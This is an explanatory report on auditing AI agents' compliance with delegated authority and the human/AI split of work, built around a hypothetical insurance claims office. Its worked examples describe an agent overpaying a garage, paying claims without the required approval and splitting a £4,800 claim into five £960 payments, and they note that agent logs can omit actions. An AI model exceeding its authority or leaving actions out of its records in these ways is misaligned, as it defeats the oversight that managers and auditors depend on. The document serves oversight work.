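# Auditing authority compliance and workforce composition in mixed human and AI organisations

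## What do the two audits compare?

A mixed organisation is one in which people and AI agents share the same work. In a customer-service department, for instance, an AI agent might handle routine refunds while staff handle disputes. Management sets limits on what each agent may do and decides how to divide the work between agents and people. An authority audit compares the agents' actions with those limits, and a mix audit compares the actual division of work with the planned one.

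An agent, in this sense, is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model reads the task and picks a tool, such as an email account or a payment system. The software calls the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks again, until the work ends or a stopping rule cuts it off. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, defines agents in roughly these terms. Auditors care about the tools because they let an agent do more than produce text, which is all a chatbot does. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents delete files, send messages and issue payments. Mistakes in these actions affect people who never saw the conversation.

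### Permission, authority and the log

To delegate is to assign someone work along with the power to do it. Organisations mostly rely on human staff to know where an assignment ends. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) gives the everyday example of an engineer who has access to live systems and restarts another team's service without being asked. Although no access control stopped the engineer, the restart is still an incident, usually called an unauthorized change.

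Kanchi uses the example to distinguish technical permission from delegated authority, which people often confuse. Technical permission is what the computer systems will let an agent do. Delegated authority (Kanchi calls it organizational delegation) is what the organisation has assigned the agent to do, and it is usually narrower. The gap exists because administrators grant permissions by role and seldom revise them, while managers assign work task by task, sometimes by the hour. An account that runs software releases can cancel any job in a project, even if its current ticket covers only one pipeline, the sequence of jobs behind a single release. Kanchi argues that no organisation can close the gap by reissuing access rights for every ticket. That may be too strong. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived permissions that cover a single transaction and its details, and an organisation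 can narrow the gap considerably for the actions it routes through them. Wherever a gap remains, the access-control system doesn't help find a breach, because it allowed the action and so recorded no refusal.

The other place to look is the agent's log, the running list of what the agent did. A language model by itself only produces text. The program that calls tools for it, known as the harness, usually writes the log too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the log in every one. A typical entry gives the tool, the time, and the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. The entry doesn't have to mark the action as allowed or forbidden, so a payment outside the agent's authority can look just like one inside it until somebody compares the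 entry with the limits.

### Evidence against criteria

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for gathering evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the "audit criteria". ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the definition with a note that auditors must not be responsible for what they examine.

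The criteria are the standard of comparison, and an examination without them is not an audit. David Hoyle, writing on what audit standards require, calls it a survey. A survey of an agent's month might show 612 payments averaging £430, but nobody could tell whether that was excellent or alarming without knowing what the agent should have paid.

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) include an organisation's own policies, processes and plans among the criteria an auditor can use, so the criteria need not come from a law or a regulator. A schedule of what an agent may do is a policy, and an intended split of work between agents and people is a plan, so both comparisons fit within ordinary audit practice. The plan has to be written down before the month starts, because an auditor can't check the figures against an intention that a manager states only after seeing them.

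Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out what must be settled about a claim before anyone opens the records. An auditor cannot check the claim "our agent is safe" until someone names the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Even a claim that sounds precise tends to cover less once it is made testable. In their constructed example, a firm announces that a person approves every external email. The testable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent in March, under version 3 of one policy, and it allows a person to approve emails in batches. An auditor can then find that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. The scope has to be set first because an auditor who has already read the records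 can, in good faith, draw it so that an awkward email falls outside.

Auditing is easy to confuse with testing, which developers do before anyone relies on a model, and with monitoring, which operators do while an agent runs. Nian and colleagues distinguish these activities by what a person can see at each point. Before deployment, a tester can inspect the code and configuration but cannot see what the system will do. In the email example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's list of tools shows that it could email any address in the world, but not whether it emailed anyone in March.

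Live monitoring catches actions as they happen and can block them, but only within the boundary of the system doing the monitoring. An audit comes too late to block anything, but it can combine records from several systems and cover a whole period. A mix audit depends on this, because nobody can know an agent's share of a month's work until the month is over. However, an auditor cannot recreate evidence that the live systems did not record at the time.

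An auditor who has criteria still has to find out what happens in practice. ICAEW's *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI* (2026), advice from a British accountancy body to internal auditors, warns against auditing AI "in theory rather than in practice" and tells them to look for unofficial tools as well as approved ones. It also says that over 60% of organisations using AI report having no clear documentation of who is accountable for AI-driven decisions. ICAEW names no survey behind this figure, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, many authority audits would stall at the start because the auditor would have no written limits to compare practice with.

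### An invented claims office

A hypothetical insurance claims office plans for 1,000 claims a month and has one AI agent working alongside its human claims handlers.

| Size of claim | Planned per month | What the agent may do | Agent settles, by design | People settle, by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: up to £1,000 | 600 | Settle the claim alone | 540 | 60 |
| Medium: over £1,000, up to £5,000 | 300 | Pay only after a named person has approved payee and amount | 0 | 300 |
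| Large: over £5,000 | 100 | Nothing without a person's decision | 0 | 100 |
| All claims | 1,000 | | 540 | 460 |

On a medium claim, the agent can do the preparation and send the money, but the person who approves the claim makes the decision, so the office counts the claim as that person's. (An office that measured work in hours instead of claims would get different shares.) The agent's technical permission is far wider than anything in the third column, because its payment account can send any amount to anyone.

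The row for small claims differs from the others. The agent has authority to settle all 600, but the plan assigns it 90% of them and leaves the other 60 to people so that they stay in practice. The plan therefore has the agent settle 54% of all claims, which is less than its authority would allow.

Suppose that two claims handlers fall ill and the office sends every small claim to the agent for a month. The agent settles all 600, pays the right people the right amounts, and does nothing else without approval, so it passes an authority audit. But the agent's share has risen from 54% to 60%, and the number of small claims that people handled has fallen from 60 to none. The office fails its mix audit because, although an office might tolerate the six extra points, no sensible tolerance would allow a drop from 60 practice claims to zero.

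Suppose that in a different month the agent settles exactly 540 small claims and people settle the other 460 claims. On one medium claim, a handler approves £2,400 for a repair garage, but the agent pays the garage £2,900. The handler decided the claim, so the totals are unchanged and the office passes the mix audit. But it fails the authority audit on that one claim in a thousand, because nobody authorised a payment of £2,900.

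The results can diverge like this because an authority audit checks actions one at a time and a mix audit checks a total. A single improper payment doesn't show up in a total, and a month of proper payments can still add up to a division of work that nobody chose.

### Three systems that keep records

An auditor needs records from more than one place to catch the £2,900. The office keeps these records in three systems, which correspond to the three in Zhao and colleagues' example of the emailing agent.

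The agent's own log is the most detailed record, but the agent is the party under examination. For the garage, the harness recorded the claim number, the tool called, the payee, the amount, the time and perhaps a reference to the approval.

The authorization server issues permissions. Kasselman and colleagues recommend building it on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegated access. The agent requests access, and the server checks its policy and, where necessary, asks a signed-in person to approve. The agent then receives an access token, a digital pass that it presents to the system it is trying to use. The recorded permission behind the token is called a grant. In the garage case, the server holds a grant that the agent cannot edit, containing the handler's name, the garage, the figure of £2,400 and the time of approval.

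The gateway is a checkpoint that every payment must go through before leaving the office. Other organisations have one for email. The office's gateway keeps its own list of what left, for whom and when, and that list shows that the garage received £2,900. The gateway does not compare payments with grants, though a stricter one could, so the extra £500 went through.

The auditor finds the discrepancy by comparing the grant with the gateway's entry, and the agent's log helps to tie both to the same claim. The server and the gateway provide independent records as long as neither the agent nor the team that runs it controls either system. This condition may well not hold in a small office where one engineer looks after all three systems.

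Having several records also lets the auditor check the log for two things that financial auditors have long checked, which ISA 315, an international auditing standard, calls occurrence and completeness. Occurrence means that a recorded event really happened, and completeness means that every event that belongs in the record is there. ACCA, an accountancy body, explains the difference to its students with a company's sales. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries in the sales ledger and traces each one back to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order. To test completeness, the auditor picks customers' orders and traces them forward to the ledger, because an auditor who starts from the ledger will never come across a sale that nobody entered.

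The same procedure works on the agent, with its log in place of the ledger. The auditor takes a payment from the log and looks for it on the gateway's list. If it is missing, the payment never went out. The transfer may have failed, or the log entry may be false. Then the auditor takes a payment from the gateway's list and looks for it in the log. If it is missing, the agent may have acted by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have made the payment from the agent's account. Zhao and colleagues give these explanations for an email recorded only at the gateway. Dai and colleagues use the same two-way check to find entries that a harness has left out or made up.

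Both audits depend on a complete log. In an authority audit, a single payment missing from the log may have broken the rules, and 999 proper entries are no evidence of whether it did. In a mix audit, missing entries distort the count. If the log had lost 40 of the agent's 540 claims, an auditor who relied on it alone to count them would put the agent's share of the 1,000 claims at 50% instead of 54%.

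A complete record is even harder to get for the work that people do. The three systems record the agent's steps, the approvals and the payments, so a claims handler who spends an afternoon correcting the agent's draft letters leaves no entry in any of them.

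## What authority was the agent given?

The auditor starts with a baseline, a statement of what authority the organisation had assigned to the agent at each point in the audit period, and draws it from documents that the agent did not write. An auditor who starts with the agent's log may infer the agent's limits from its conduct. For example, if the log shows that a claims agent paid forty garages in March, the auditor might assume that paying garages was part of its job.

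### Permission and authority as sets

Kanchi gives auditors a definition of a scope violation that they can apply. A scope violation is an action that changes something and that the agent has technical permission, but not delegated authority, to take. In set notation, these actions lie in P \ D, where P is the set of actions the agent has technical permission to take and D is the smaller set within P that it also has delegated authority to take.

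In the claims office, P contains payments of any amount to anyone. D contains payments of up to £1,000 on small claims, and payments on medium claims if a named person approved the payee and amount. The £2,900 payment to the garage is in P but not in D, because the handler approved £2,400.

Intent doesn't matter in Kanchi's test, so an agent that overpays because it misread an invoice gets the same verdict as one that overpays deliberately. Only a delegation record counts as evidence of ownership, so a folder's name, such as "agent claims", doesn't show that anyone assigned the folder to the agent.

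Kanchi's definition of a scope violation leaves out some things that an organisation may care about. An agent that pays £700 on a claim worth £300 has made a poor decision within its authority. The definition also doesn't cover an agent that only reads a file, because reading changes nothing. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes an analyst who asks for a summary of a company's liabilities when one relevant memo is in a restricted workspace. If the systems let an agent open the memo, that would breach the restriction but would not be a scope violation. An organisation that worries about confidentiality has to include reading in its criteria as well.

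P is wider than D mainly because roles change slowly while tasks change by the hour. Narrow permissions also mean more requests for users to approve. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. An administrator who wants to avoid that will grant broad permission in advance.

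Sometimes P grows without anyone deciding that it should. Tallam reports a fault in a working company platform, where a gateway was supposed to confine each session to one shared workspace. When that step failed, the gateway silently let the session continue with wider access. Another part of the platform reported success even though the confinement had not taken effect. An auditor should therefore determine P from what the systems enforced that day, because the administrator's settings may be narrower.

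### Where the organisation writes authority down

D is harder to establish than P because it seldom sits in one place. The claims office might have all of these:

| Source | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation schedule | Which kinds of action belong to which agent or post | The agent settles small claims; people decide the rest |
| Spending limit | The highest single payment or daily total | £1,000 a claim, £20,000 a day |
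| Task instruction | What to do now, and on which case | "Settle Tuesday's storm claims" |
| Standing approval | Advance consent to a class of similar actions | Up to £150 to a named towing firm, until 30 June |
| Grant | Permission for stated actions, on record at the authorization server | £2,400 to the garage |

An instruction or a grant can use or narrow the authority in the schedule but cannot extend it, because the schedule comes from whoever has the power to assign the work at all. Suppose the schedule lets handlers approve payments of up to £5,000 and only a manager may approve more. A handler approves £7,000 by mistake, and the authorization server issues the grant because nobody configured the limit there. The grant is good evidence of who approved what, but the payment is still outside D.

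Documents can also contradict each other. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a design for software that enforces delegated limits, applies prohibitions first and then lets specific rules override general ones. It also rejects any task description that exceeds the receiving agent's authority. Suppose the schedule bars payments on claims under fraud investigation, and a handler tells the agent to settle one of those claims today. Under this order, the prohibition prevails, even though the instruction is more specific and more recent.

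Muruaga chose this order for software, and an organisation could reasonably choose another. An emergency service, for example, might want the person on duty to be able to override almost anything. But the organisation has to write the order down before a conflict arises. Otherwise, an auditor who decides which side should prevail is making policy, and would do better to report the conflict as the finding.

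The version of a document matters as much as its rank. Suppose the office cuts the agent's limit from £1,000 to £800 at noon on 14 May. A £950 payment is within authority at 11:40 but not at 12:20. An auditor who checks the earlier payment in June against the current schedule would wrongly report a breach. If the office had raised the limit instead, the same mistake would excuse a real breach. The auditor has to apply the version in force at the time of the payment, because nobody can comply with a rule that doesn't exist yet and because management could otherwise erase a breach by editing a document. For the same reason, Kasselman and colleagues require an organisation's policy to be versioned and reviewable, though they allow any suitable format.

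"In force" also needs a definition. A manager may sign the new limit at noon and an engineer may load it into the agent's instructions at four. If the limit takes effect when signed, payments of £950 made in between are breaches caused by the slow update, but if it takes effect when loaded, they aren't breaches. Either rule is workable, but the office must choose one in advance.

A long task can outlast the authority it started under. Tallam sets out three moments at which a system could check:

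- At the start of the task. This is simple, but the agent can carry on with authority that someone has since withdrawn.
- At each step. This catches the withdrawal, but may strand a half-finished job.
- Before handing over the result. This keeps an improper result from the person who asked for it, but only after the agent has done the work.

Tallam treats the choice as a governance decision with no single right answer. For payments, an earlier check seems fairly clearly better, since a check at the end comes after the money has gone.

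### When one agent passes work to another

Many agents hand parts of a job to other agents. In the claims office, a handler might approve a repair, the claims agent might prepare the payment, and a separate payments agent might send it. The auditor then needs a baseline for every step.

Nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. Muruaga makes this rule exact by having the infrastructure calculate the authority at each link in the delegation chain as the overlap between the previous holder's authority and the receiver's role. The receiver can use only the resources, actions and classes of data that both permit, and must follow the prohibitions from both.

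Suppose that the handler approves £2,400 for the garage and that the payments agent's role covers garage payments of up to £10,000. The payments agent may pay this garage £2,400 on this claim. Its role's higher limit doesn't allow it to pay more, because nobody passed on authority for more than £2,400. If its role covered payments only up to £2,000, it could not make the payment even with the handler's approval, and the claims agent would have to find another way to get the garage paid.

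Limits on totals need more care than limits on single actions. Suppose the claims agent has a daily limit of £20,000, has spent £19,500, and then hands work to the payments agent. If the payments agent starts with a fresh £20,000, the two agents can spend £39,500 between them, though neither exceeds the limit alone. Muruaga therefore counts what the previous holder has spent against each receiver's limit. Muruaga's proof that the possible damage never grows from one link to the next depends on this accounting. Two payments agents working at the same time would also have to share one running total, or each could spend the last £500.

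The rule of overlap has a drawback, because organisations have specialists to do what other people lack the authority to do. A junior employee who can't pay a supplier sends the invoice to the finance department, which checks it and pays. The employee is requesting the payment rather than delegating it, and the finance department acts on its own authority. An agent can work in the same way if the schedule gives it its own authority and provides for an independent check. The auditor needs to know whether a payment was delegated or requested, because only a delegated payment depends on the authority of the person who passed it on.

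An auditor can only work this out if the chain left records. Tallam's standard is that a reviewer should be able to reach a conclusion without rerunning the workflow or querying the permissions that happen to be live on the day of the review. To meet it, the record of each link has to contain:

- who passed the authority on, and who received it
- the actions, payees and amounts it covered, and the prohibitions that came with it
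- how much of any shared limit remained
- when it began and ended, and whether anyone withdrew it earlier
- the version of the policy in force
- a reference to the link before it, so that the chain leads back to a person or to a standing assignment.

For example, if the claims agent's handover to the payments agent doesn't include an amount, the auditor can see that the handler approved £2,400 and the garage received £2,900, but can't tell which agent made the error.

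### Tokens that name the person and the agent

The agent's access token, which usually consists of labelled fields, can contain some of this information. In the scheme that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, the "client_id" field identifies the agent and the "sub" (subject) field identifies the person or system on whose behalf the agent acts. South describes a further field, "act" (actor), which marks that a delegation has taken place and identifies the party now acting. Muruaga notes that this field can also contain nested entries for earlier actors, so that one token lists the handler, the claims agent and the payments agent.

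Without the two names, an auditor may not know whose limits to apply. South observes that services often log an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it. Suppose the claims agent uses a handler's login to pay £3,000 that nobody has separately approved. The payment is within the handler's authority but exceeds the agent's. If the log shows only the handler, the auditor would check the payment against the handler's authority instead of the agent's.

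Muruaga points out, however, that the standard provides a record of who acted for whom but doesn't narrow the authority from one link to the next. A token could list all three parties correctly and still carry permission to pay anyone. The auditor has to work out separately where the permissions overlap, using the schedule and the link records.

The recommendations of Kasselman and colleagues are part of a broader model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which is unrelated to the AI management system in ISO 42001 that shares its abbreviation. The model covers an agent's identifier, its credentials, its permissions, the monitoring of its conduct, and the policy behind all of these. Very little of the technology is new. *Assembly Required*, an IDPro article by one of the draft's authors, calls the problem an "assembly gap", meaning that the necessary standards existed but nobody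 had put them together for agents.

AIMS is still a draft. The first version appeared in March 2026 and the fourth on 6 July. By 9 September, an Internet Engineering Task Force working group had adopted it and replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Zhao and colleagues, who work from the successor's first version, stress that a "MUST" in such a document binds people who implement it but creates no legal duty.

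The parts of AIMS useful to an auditor are a single stable identifier for each agent, a list of facts that every audit record must contain, and the principle that checking compliance means comparing recorded evidence with the organisation's policy. Zhao and colleagues found that the list includes the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A claims office that recorded only the minimum would know that the agent requested a payment, but not that it was to the garage or for £2,900.

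AIMS also does not supply the baseline, because it leaves the content of the policy to each organisation. The draft assumes that an agent receives a "mission", usually in ordinary language, but treats translating that mission into specific permissions as out of scope. Each organisation therefore still has to determine D itself, and most of the awkward cases arise at this step.

### Cases where the baseline is unclear

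A handler tells the agent to "tidy this up" and points to a folder of closed claims. The agent renames files, merges duplicates and deletes forty old drafts. According to South, such cases are difficult because an instruction in ordinary language leaves the agent to work out how far its authority extends, whereas a click on a button makes the user's intent clear.

Under a generous reading, D becomes whatever the agent thought the handler wanted, which leaves the audit nothing to check. Muruaga avoids this by requiring the person to declare the purpose and limits at the start, so that nobody infers them from the agent's behaviour. Under a strict reading, the agent may do only what someone has spelled out, and nearly every useful task would become a string of breaches. An organisation can reduce this problem with a written default that lets a general instruction cover ordinary steps that staff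 can reverse, but requires explicit words for anything irreversible. Under that default, the renaming is fine and a permanent deletion is a breach. If the office has no default, and neither the schedule nor the folder's own rules mention deletion, the verdict should be undecidable.

An agent's credential can outlast its assignment. For example, an agent might cover for an absent colleague until five o'clock on Friday, then make a payment at six because its token still works. The payment is in P but no longer in D. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent credential to have an expiry time, but the auditor also needs to know when the assignment ended. Tallam cites work by Parakhin (2026) which finds that the number of unauthorised actions can grow with the agent's speed multiplied by the lifetime of the token. An agent that makes ten payments a minute could make 600 on a token with an hour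 left. A permission that allows a fixed number of actions avoids this problem, because the limit doesn't depend on how fast the agent works.

A harder case is an employee who uses an agent to do something the employee isn't allowed to do. A trainee with a £500 limit asks the claims agent to settle a claim at £900. The agent may settle small claims alone, up to £1,000. If the trainee chose the figure and the agent carried out the order, the trainee's limit applies and the payment is a breach. Computer scientists call this failure a confused deputy, meaning a program with wide powers that uses them for someone who lacks them. But if the trainee only drew attention to the claim, and the agent assessed the file and reached £900 by itself, the agent used its own authority and stayed within it. A token that names the trainee as subject suggests delegation, but it won't show who chose the figure,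 so the auditor also needs the trainee's message and the agent's assessment.

### Obeying the firm and binding the firm

Approval sometimes arrives after the event. On the Monday after the garage payment, a manager looks at the invoice, sees that the repair really did cost £2,900, and signs it off. The office may be quite right to let the payment stand. But its policy required approval before payment, and at the moment of payment there was approval for only £2,400. The breach remains in the audit. (Whether an approval given in time actually controls anything is a separate matter.)

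Lawyers might see the same signature differently. The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, separates whether a representative obeyed the firm from whether the representative's act binds the firm. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a representative's actual authority is close to D. It covers what the representative reasonably understands the firm to have instructed, expressly or by implication.

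Apparent authority depends on what outsiders reasonably believe because of the firm's own conduct. Suppose the agent agreed the £2,900 with the garage by email before paying. If the office had given the agent an official address and honoured the agent's agreements for a year, the garage might well be entitled to the full amount, even though the agent had exceeded its instructions. The garage has never seen P or D, so neither determines whether the agent had apparent authority. The agent's own claim that it could agree any price would not normally be enough, because the belief has to come from something the firm did. A garage that knew about the £2,400 limit could hardly claim to have relied on a higher one.

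A firm that knows the material facts can ratify an unauthorised act, which means adopting it afterwards. Courts then generally treat the act as authorised from the start. A manager who signs a batch of payments without noticing the extra £500 has probably not ratified it, because the manager didn't know a material fact.

These doctrines were developed for human representatives. An AI system is not a legal person, and how far courts will apply the doctrines to one is unsettled. A court might instead treat the agent's email as the firm's own message, sent through its own equipment. On either approach, the office could owe the garage the full £2,900 even though the agent exceeded its limits. Zhao and colleagues likewise separate the verdict on whether an action met a stated policy from any judgement about legal responsibility. The manager's signature on Monday may settle who pays the extra £500,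 but the authority audit for that month still records one breach.

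## How does an auditor decide whether an agent exceeded its authority?

Once the auditor knows what authority the agent had on each day, the remaining work is to compare it with what the agent did. The comparison needs a definite claim to test. A manager at the claims office might say that the agent never pays a medium claim without approval. It becomes what Zhao and colleagues call an auditable claim once someone has filled in the four items that they require:

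| What to specify | The office's entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Delegation schedule, version 6: the agent may pay a claim of over £1,000 and up to £5,000 only after a named person has approved the payee and the amount |
| Actions and period | Every payment by the agent on a medium claim, 1–30 September |
| Records and their writers | The approval log (authorization server), the list of payments (gateway), and the agent's log, which ties each payment to a claim number (harness) |
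| Decision rule | Contradicted, supported or undecidable, as defined below |

Zhao and colleagues adapted this list from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts. Before accepting such work, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. If the company that runs the gateway refuses to hand over its list, the office's claim isn't auditable, however carefully it is worded. If the company loses the list later, the claim is still auditable, but the audit may end without an answer.

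### Three possible verdicts

The definitions apply to any claim that every action in scope met a stated policy:

- The verdict is "contradicted" when the required records establish that an authenticated action within the scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that ought to contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- The verdict is "supported" when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms.
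- The verdict is "undecidable" in all other cases, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Here, "authenticated" means that the auditor has good grounds to believe that the action took place and that this agent took it. A missing approval needs the extra condition because a gap in a log could mean either that nobody approved the payment or that somebody did and the entry has since disappeared.

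The auditor judges the office's claim about a whole month from verdicts on single payments. Nian and colleagues use a parallel set of verdicts for single actions: comply, violate or undecidable. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log format leaves out, the log can't show whether an action complied with that rule, however many entries it contains. If an approval log recorded names and times but no amounts, the auditor couldn't clear any medium claim, because the schedule requires approval of the amount.

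### One claim and five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply their method to the firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and a grant that the agent obtains on its own behalf doesn't count. The claim is that every such email in March 2026 complied with this policy.

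Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step, which shows how the firm meant the agent to work. But the configuration doesn't record emails, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true.

Suppose the auditor also has the records for March. Three of them agree about an email labelled tx-19. The authorization server recorded that a user called Alvarez approved the recipient and the file's hash at 10:02:11. The agent's log cites that approval. At 10:02:15 the mail gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. This email complied, though the records don't show how carefully Alvarez looked at it. The auditor still has to match all the other emails before settling the claim about March.

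Another email, tx-23, went to a press address, and the gateway shows that it left. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window under Alvarez's account, but no grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which a person could have approved the email, and it contains no grant that covers it. The email therefore violated the policy, which requires a grant from the server, and it contradicts the claim about March. Alvarez may well have clicked the button and wanted the email to go, but a confirmation in the agent's own software isn't a grant from the server.

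Like the entry for the press email, the agent's entry for tx-31 doesn't name a grant. But the auditor can't tell whether one existed, because a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour and the agent's entry lacks the correlation identifier, a shared reference that would tie it to entries in other systems. Zhao and colleagues say that reporting a violation here would be an error, because approval may have been given even though the records don't show it. The verdict on this email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log separately as a failure of record-keeping.

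Finally, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four. The signature protects the entries in the log but can't show that an entry was never written. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, but a person may have sent it from the same account, so the auditor can't say that the agent committed a violation. The verdict is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, identifies the sender.

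### Why one exception is enough

The press email alone contradicts the claim about March, so nothing the auditor could learn about the undecidable emails would make the claim true. Even without the press email, the auditor would have to match every delivery on the gateway's list to a grant before the claim had support.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a careful auditor can't avoid this asymmetry. Suppose the agent may have sent two emails in March, both with approval, or may have sent those two plus a third without approval and left the third out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log reads the same entries in both cases and so has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if there were three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there were two, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". If every email must pass through a gateway, the two cases produce different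 records and the auditor can tell them apart.

The proof assumes that the server and the gateway keep accurate records, and that the agent and its team may leave actions out of their records but never invent any. An auditor shouldn't rely on the assumption that they never invent actions. If an agent's log might contain false entries, the auditor needs the gateway's confirmation before reporting a violation. The gateway helps only if the agent can't bypass it.

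There is no evidence yet on how well the method works in practice. Zhao and colleagues constructed the email case for teaching, ran no agent and did not test the method. They describe a test in which testers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the records, and trim a log and sign it again. The testers would then count correct verdicts and false reports of contradiction, and time each check. Until someone runs this test, nobody knows whether two auditors with the same records would usually agree.

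### The claims office in September

The office's auditor starts from the gateway's list. The auditor adds up the payments on each claim, using the claim numbers in the agent's log, and picks out the medium claims. For each of these, the auditor searches the approval log for an entry that a named person made before the payment, with the same payee and amount.

The agent settled 22 medium claims for which this search finds no approval. The approval log is complete for 19 of them, so the agent paid them without approval, which is a violation in each case. The other 3 are undecidable because a disk failure destroyed two days of the log, and a handler could have approved the payments on either day.

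A handler can approve a payment at any time between the claim's arrival and the payment, so the auditor has to consider the two lost days for every claim that was open then, even if the agent paid it a week later.

The 19 violations contradict the manager's claim, and the true number lies between 19 and 22. Before calling the other three cases undecidable, the auditor should look for the lost approvals elsewhere. The server may have emailed the handler a receipt, or the payment system may have kept the signed token. A handler's memory of approving something in September is much weaker evidence and isn't among the records the office agreed to use.

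Financial auditors would instead count 22 deviations at the office. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), the New Zealand edition of the international standard on audit sampling, covers items that an auditor cannot check, for instance because the documents are lost. If there is no suitable alternative check, the auditor must treat the item as a deviation from the control. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an American standard on the same subject, ordinarily requires this too.

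The counts differ because a financial auditor is deciding whether to rely on the approval step, while an authority auditor is deciding whether to report that the agent acted without authority. It would be unwise to rely on a step that leaves no evidence, but PCAOB itself points out that a payment without evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised. The office's report can give both figures by saying that the agent settled 19 claims without approval and that the office can't show approval for 22 claims.

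The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) kept the same distinction in *Government Purchase Cards*, an audit of small purchases on government cards. GAO found little evidence of improper purchases, but warned that incomplete documentation increased the risk of undetected misuse. It left the Department of the Interior out of the government-wide results because Interior's policy was different. Interior had given cardholders blanket authority for most small purchases, so a missing approval for one of those purchases would not be a violation, as it would be under a policy that required approval.

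### Limits per claim and per payment

One of the 19 violations was a £4,800 claim that the agent paid in five parts of £960. The office set the agent's limit at £1,000 a claim, so an auditor has to add the parts together before testing them. If the auditor tested each payment separately, all five would pass. The total makes this a medium claim, and nobody approved it. The office's controls could also have missed the violation if an engineer had set them to check one payment at a time.

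The decision rule should also state what counts as one violation. This office counts claims, so it records one violation for all five payments. An office that counts payments would record five if the file showed a £4,800 loss from the start, because every payment then needed approval. It would record four if the damage looked like a £960 repair until more was found, because the first payment was then within the agent's authority and the breach began when the second took the total to £1,920.

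The agent may not have been evading anything, since a builder could have sent five invoices. But people do split purchases to stay under limits. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a cardholder at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where the limit for supplies was $3,000. The cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then another 16 from the same vendor 22 minutes later. In a sample of 130 purchases, auditors found 23 that staff had split to avoid this limit.

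An auditor needs to check both single payments and totals. At one VA health care system, the VA Office of Inspector General found 211 purchases that exceeded a spending threshold and 178 that were parts of split purchases. Since 154 purchases were in both groups, a check against the threshold alone would have missed 24 of the split ones.

Adding up payments by claim number works only if the agent used a single number. If it had opened five claims of £960 for the same storm damage, each claim's total would have looked fine. The auditor should therefore also group payments by payee, policyholder and date of loss. This will group some honest payments too, so a garage that repairs five customers' cars in a week can look like one that split a single bill. A later item in the *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a search of more than 7 million VA card transactions from 2019, in which auditors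 matched details such as the date and the merchant. They identified some 226,000 potential split purchases, and somebody would have to investigate each one before calling it a violation.

### Testing everything or testing a sample

Zhao and colleagues do not cover sampling, but an auditor with many records for a month has to decide whether to use it. Software can compare every payment with the approval log in minutes. Other checks need a person to read a claim file or telephone a garage, and there may not be time to do that for every action. In that case, the auditor can check a random sample and draw a conclusion about the population, meaning every action in scope.

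Suppose the agent took 20,000 actions in September, including letters and file updates, and the auditor checks 300 at random and finds no exceptions. If the true rate of exceptions were 1%, each action picked would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 300 were clean would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At a higher rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%.

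When a random sample of *n* items contains no exceptions, statisticians put the upper limit on the true exception rate at roughly 3/*n*. This agrees with a PCAOB example in which the highest tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 items contains no exceptions. The auditor may then conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low.

If an auditor samples 300 of an agent's 20,000 actions and finds no violations, that is good evidence that at least 99% of the actions were within the agent's authority. It can't support the claim that the agent never exceeded its authority, because the other 1% could be as many as 200 actions. A single violation in the sample would disprove that claim.

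Only a full test can support a claim that contains "every" or "never". A full test is also necessary where one violation could do serious harm. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting the risk of sampling. In the claims office, that probably means all the large claims. Another reason for a full test is that a sample can easily miss rare violations. The claim in which the garage received £2,900 instead of £2,400 was one of a thousand, and a random sample of 300 would miss it seven times out of ten.

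When a limit applies to the total paid on a claim, the auditor should sample claims and retrieve every payment on each one. An auditor who samples individual payments might draw one of the five £960 payments and pass it. For a daily spending limit, the auditor should sample whole days.

The auditor should draw a sample of payments from the gateway's list, as in the full test, and the sample should cover the whole period. An agent's errors may cluster, because a faulty update can affect everything it does for an afternoon. If the agent works steadily through 20 working days, 300 payments picked at random will include about seven or eight from any given afternoon, while the first 300 payments of the month would probably include none.

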